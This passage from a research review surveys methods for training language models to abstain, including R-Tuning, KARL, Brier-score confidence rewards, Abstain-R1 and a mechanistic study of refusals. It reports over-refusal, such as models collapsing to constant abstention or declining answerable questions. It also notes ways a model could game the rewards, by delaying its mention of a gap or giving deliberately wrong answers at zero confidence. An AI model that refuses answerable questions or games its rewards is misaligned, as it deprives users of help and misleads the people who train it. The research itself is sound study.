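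These figures don't show that the failures on unanswerable questions have disappeared. The findings that faded most were mainly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while many that lasted concerned preferences and judgement. Failing to spot a missing definition looks like a failure of ability, but answering after spotting it looks more like a preference. If the pattern holds, models would improve faster at spotting unanswerable questions than at declining to answer them, but this is a guess based on broad categories.

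AgentAbstain tests the most recent models in these studies of abstention, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. When a tool is missing, they do far better than the small models in The Reasoning Trap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 abstained every time a necessary tool was absent, counting only task pairs in which they completed the sound version. Contradictory instructions and conflicting evidence remained hard, with average abstention rates of 33% and 28% across all models.

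Progress also differed between developers. Correct abstention rose by 13 points across successive Claude models and by 22 points across successive Gemini models, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. The benchmark predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and these opposite trends make it risky to extrapolate to either model. All the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, so GPT-6 Astra's lower hallucination rate there is evidence about how it handles facts it doesn't know, not about how it handles questions that lack a necessary condition.

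## Training models to abstain

Developers can easily train a model to say "I don't know" more often, but it is much harder to make it say so when asked for an obscure person's birthday and still name the capital of France. Early methods gave the model examples of when to abstain, and later ones reward it for abstaining when it should.

### Labels from the model's own mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the correct answer to every training question, including questions it could not have answered itself. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches the model to produce an answer whether or not it has one. Their alternative works as follows:

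1. The model answers every question in the training set once.
2. The researchers separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. They write out each question with its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model on these texts.

One variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Another sorts the questions without using correct answers. It samples ten answers per question and labels as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers disagree most. This version generally did at least as well.

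The researchers tested the method on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On three sets of questions that have no right answer, such as questions about invented concepts, the models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on these sets. Results on answerable questions were mixed. On unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the method made the 13-billion-parameter model better at ranking right answers above wrong ones but made the 7-billion-parameter model worse at it.

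### Why the labels go stale

Fine-tuning models to abstain often makes them decline questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which such fine-tuning cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. They attribute the problem to two conflicts in the training data.

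Training a model on questions labeled "I don't know" can create two conflicts. First, similar questions can get opposite labels. If a model can give one minor composer's birthday but not another's, training teaches it to answer one question and decline a nearly identical one. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, but the labels describe the model as it was before. A question can keep its "I don't know" label after the model has become able to answer it.

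To measure the second effect, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only the questions it already answered best. Among MMLU questions where the model had given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. This shows that labels made before training can be out of date by the end of it. The 69% includes any rise, even one from 0.1 to 0.2, so it is not necessarily the share of questions the model could now answer.

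To fix this, they do this trial fine-tuning first and discard the "I don't know" labels for questions on which the model improved. From the remaining unknown questions, they keep those on which the model is least certain. But a single trial run can only approximate how the model will change during the real training.

### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores whatever the model writes at the time. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each question, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

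Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two questions. On question 1 it gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. On question 2 it gives six wrong answers and two abstentions. The table shows each reward minus the group's average (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which does not change the signs):

| Reward | Question 1: right | Question 1: wrong | Question 1: abstention | Question 2: wrong | Question 2: abstention |
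|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

When a model is rewarded only for right answers, abstaining never scores above the average of its attempts at the same question. Training makes abstention less likely whenever another attempt succeeds, and never makes it more likely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions, and abstention soon fell to zero. The share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and it answered the rest wrongly.

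The second reward has three outcomes and corresponds to the threshold rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. In the example, it makes abstention more likely on both questions.

### The abstention trap

This reward can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, the model gets no correct answers to many questions, so when its attempts at one of them include both wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average. Gao and colleagues found that such groups of attempts were the most common of those from which the model could learn about abstaining. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned to recall more facts. With a batch size of 64, it was soon abstaining 100% of the time. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so none was above average and learning stopped.

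KARL, their method, makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is, the question counts as known, and abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the example, this would make abstention less likely on question 1 and more likely on question 2.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the correctness-only reward, which does not encourage abstention when every attempt fails. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. When the first stage used the correctness-only reward for all questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

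The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns are right answers minus λ times wrong ones.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward for three outcomes | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
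| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL reduced wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and slightly raised right ones. But its advantage over the fixed reward depends on the penalty λ. It led by 2.6 points at λ = 1 but trailed at λ = 3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed reward led even at λ = 1, by 6.8 to 2.1. KARL came first on seven of the eight combinations of model and test by the researchers' reliability score, which gives more weight to how many questions the model answers.

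KARL's models probably answer more often because the method counts a question as known if even one of eight answers is right. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, this will happen 57% of the time. Abstaining then earns −1, although an answer would probably be wrong.

### Keeping rare successes alive

Arora and colleagues, whose cautious model made far fewer errors on AIME, found the same kind of collapse in a simpler setting. Their agent could try to solve a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. It earned 1 for reaching the goal, c for the safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With c at 0.3 or more, a standard algorithm soon sent the agent to the safe square every time. With c at 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square.

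They explain why a collapsed model does not recover. The standard objective is the expected reward, which for a language model is

P(right) + c × P(abstain)

If the model abstains with a probability of 0.999, a small change to its weights hardly affects the probability of a right answer. The updates shrink almost to nothing, and the model stays where it is. The researchers therefore maximise a different quantity:

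(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. When right answers become rare, the slope of P shrinks roughly in proportion to P, and dividing by P cancels the shrinkage. A rare right answer can then still move the model away from constant abstention. The algorithm must sample a right answer for this to happen, and it did better in the maze with more attempts per task.

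The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a model has a probability s of being right whenever it answers a certain question. To maximise expected reward, it should answer if s is above c and otherwise abstain. To maximise the logarithmic objective, it should also always answer if s is above c, but if s is below c it should answer with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s), which limits its overall probability of giving a wrong answer to 1 − c. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the model would answer 22% of the time and be wrong 20% of the time, whereas maximising expected reward would make it always abstain.

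A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with the standard objective and c = 0.4, ended up abstaining on every training problem. Trained with logarithms instead, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

Caution did not always reduce the success rate. In Minesweeper, where the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, the safe outcome was an unfinished game in which the model had not hit a mine. With no reward for this outcome, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that careful play led to positions that were easier to win. Without the reward for safe outcomes, the model made many of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward.

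### Rewarding honest confidence

With a three-outcome reward, the developer has to choose a penalty before training, or train for several penalties as Arora and colleagues did. Another approach is to train the model to state honest confidence and let each user choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state its confidence q. The reward is

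R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward follows in three steps:

1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².
2. A wrong answer earns −q².
3. The average is p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q², which equals p² − (q − p)².

The last term is never positive and is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. If the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives only 0.09.

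The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The honest 60% answer would earn −0.24.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest answer would be

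p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 65%, so the model would again do better with a deliberately wrong answer. A larger bonus for right answers would lower this limit but could not remove it, because for very unlikely answers the penalty always outweighs the bonus.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information needed to answer. They also tested it on six other datasets, including SimpleQA and GSM8K.

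| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

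After training for correctness alone, the model's calibration error was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, so it must have claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The honest-confidence reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

On the other tests, the error was 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. The AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the model could still rank its answers about as well on unfamiliar questions, although its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy.

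The reward reduced error more than the written analysis of uncertainty that came with it. Prompting the ordinary reasoning model to write such an analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the new model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

A confidence score can serve users with different thresholds, but training a model directly on when to abstain may produce better decisions. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with the honest-confidence reward and made them abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. On mathematics, Arora and colleagues' own method got more right answers than these models at the same error rate, whichever threshold they chose.

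### Rewarding an account of what is missing

When a question has a missing condition, a bare "I don't know" doesn't help the user fix it. One problem gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A useful reply would say that y is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward a model for explaining this as well as for abstaining:

| Response | Sound question | Flawed question |
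|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the flaw correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

During training, a small language model compares the explanation with a reference. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on Synthetic Unanswerable Math, with about 30% flawed questions.

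On the researchers' own test, the model went from abstaining on 9.4% of flawed questions to 68.1%, and from correctly naming the flaw in 0.6% of them to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger, abstained on 52.2% and named the flaw in 46.5%. The smaller model's rate of wrongly abstaining on sound questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

The penalty for declining sound questions greatly reduced how often the model declined them. Without it, the model declined 36.2%. But even with the penalty, a model that learned to abstain did worse on sound questions. A version trained without flawed questions during reinforcement learning got 67.5% of the sound questions right and declined almost none, but it abstained on only 4.4% of the flawed ones.

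This reward trains the model to recognise flawed questions, but not to admit that a sound question is too hard. On a sound question that the model cannot solve, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so guessing is better. Suppose the model solves half of the sound questions and correctly names 80% of the flaws when it abstains. If u is the probability that a question is flawed, abstaining earns 0.86u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns 0.5(1 − u), so abstaining is better only when u is above 64%.

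The model could also learn to abstain without learning to explain reliably what was wrong with a question. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples still brought abstention on flawed questions to 65.1%, but the model named the flaw in only 8.5%. Prompting alone achieved some of the full method's effect. Five examples in the prompt, one of them flawed, raised the original model's abstention to 59.2% and its rate of correct explanations to 44.4%.

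### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Reasoning models often continue reasoning after mentioning that information is missing. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models first mentioned the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The study also tested people for comparison, and the 83 participants whose responses were analysed took about as long over flawed questions as over sound ones.

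Their reward discourages the model from continuing once it has found the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information, which another language model identifies. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer to a sound question or an abstention on a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total, it scores 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it scores 0.92.

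A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention of the gap, which would increase k without improving anything. The researchers checked for this and found that the reasoning became shorter, while the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On average, reasoning became 44% shorter and accuracy on sound questions fell by 3 points. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning much more but reduced accuracy by 9 points. Abstention on flawed questions improved by 14.7% according to the paper's abstract and by 17.5 points according to its results section.

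A reward for correctness alone, which also counted abstention on flawed questions as correct, improved abstention too, so the evidence that efficiency caused this improvement is weaker than the title suggests. The clearest benefit of the efficiency term is that the models wrote less. On flawed questions, they wrote 591 tokens on average, compared with 1,170 after training for correctness alone. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of question.

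### Transfer to new questions

After any of this training, a model might abstain because it has information about its own chances of being right, or because it has learned to abstain on certain kinds of question. The two can look identical on questions like those in training. On new questions, a model that uses information about itself should still answer what it knows, while one that has learned which kinds of question to abstain on may decline questions it could answer or attempt ones it can't.

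R-Tuning does badly on this test. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and tested it on other factual questions. They compared R-Tuning with a reward based on agreement. For each question, the model writes ten answers and says whether it is sure of each one. It earns a reward for saying "sure" when at least five of the ten answers have the same meaning as that one, and for saying "unsure" when fewer do. Right answers earn a further reward. The table shows the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, counting "unsure" as abstention:

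| Test | Before training | R-Tuning | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lowered the model's score by 8 points on familiar questions and by about 50 on the science exams. The agreement reward transferred much better, lowering the score on those exams by 13 points. But it also rewards a model for saying "sure" when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. The reward for right answers only partly offsets this.

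Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast after training on Natural Questions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 81.7% of the questions correctly with a prompt alone. After R-Tuning, it declined 87.8% and got 10.3% right. After KARL, it declined 9.1% and got 80.0% right. On biomedical questions, KARL cut wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5% and slightly increased correct ones. These results suggest that abstention transfers better when it is trained with rewards for the model's current answers than with labels from an earlier version of the model.

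Learning to spot flawed questions also transferred only partly. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose by 59 points on the researchers' own test, whose questions came largely from the same sources as its training data. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark it was not trained on, the rate rose by 10 points, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

Arora and colleagues tested a larger change of subject. They trained a model to abstain using only mathematics problems, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions about history, medicine and morals. More cautious instructions raised its average F1 score for abstention from 0.472 to 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were right with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that declines everything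 scores 0.667. The result shows that the instructions still work outside mathematics, but not how well the model picks out the questions it should decline.

### The model's own state or a learned style

A trained model, like a probe, may only be detecting hard questions, so good transfer does not prove that it has information about its own knowledge. The honest-confidence reward's AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar tests is ambiguous for the same reason.

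*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from six models to compare abstention from lack of knowledge with safety refusals. The prompts in each of its 213 sets have similar topics and wording. A prompt might ask how to find the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, or of a real private person, which it should not reveal. Each of these is matched with a prompt that the model should answer.

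For both safety refusals and knowledge-based refusals, the researchers took the average difference in activations between the prompts the model declined and their matches. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge-based ones, with an accuracy of 81% to 86%. A probe trained on knowledge-based refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds differed mainly in later layers, where knowledge-based refusals were associated with features for uncertainty and knowledge.

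Son and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to declining and then represent the reason. If so, training that strengthens the shared tendency to decline could make models abstain too often on questions unrelated to the training data. When they taught models both safety refusals and abstention, teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while teaching abstention first preserved them.

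The study partly supports both explanations. Much of the mechanism behind "I don't know" also produces a reply unrelated to knowledge, but another part is specific to "I don't know" and linked to uncertainty. That part may be responding to unfamiliar names, since many of the unanswerable prompts concerned people or things that do not exist. The study also kept only the prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out cases where a familiar name leads a model to answer when it should abstain.

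A more direct test would change what the model knows without changing the question. Researchers could take a model that declines to give the birthdays of two equally obscure people, and teach it one of the dates through ordinary text that never mentions abstaining. If the model then answered that question and still declined the other, its abstention would depend on what it knows. If it still declined both, even though it gave the new date when a prompt required an answer, it would be declining questions about obscure people whether or not it knew the answer.
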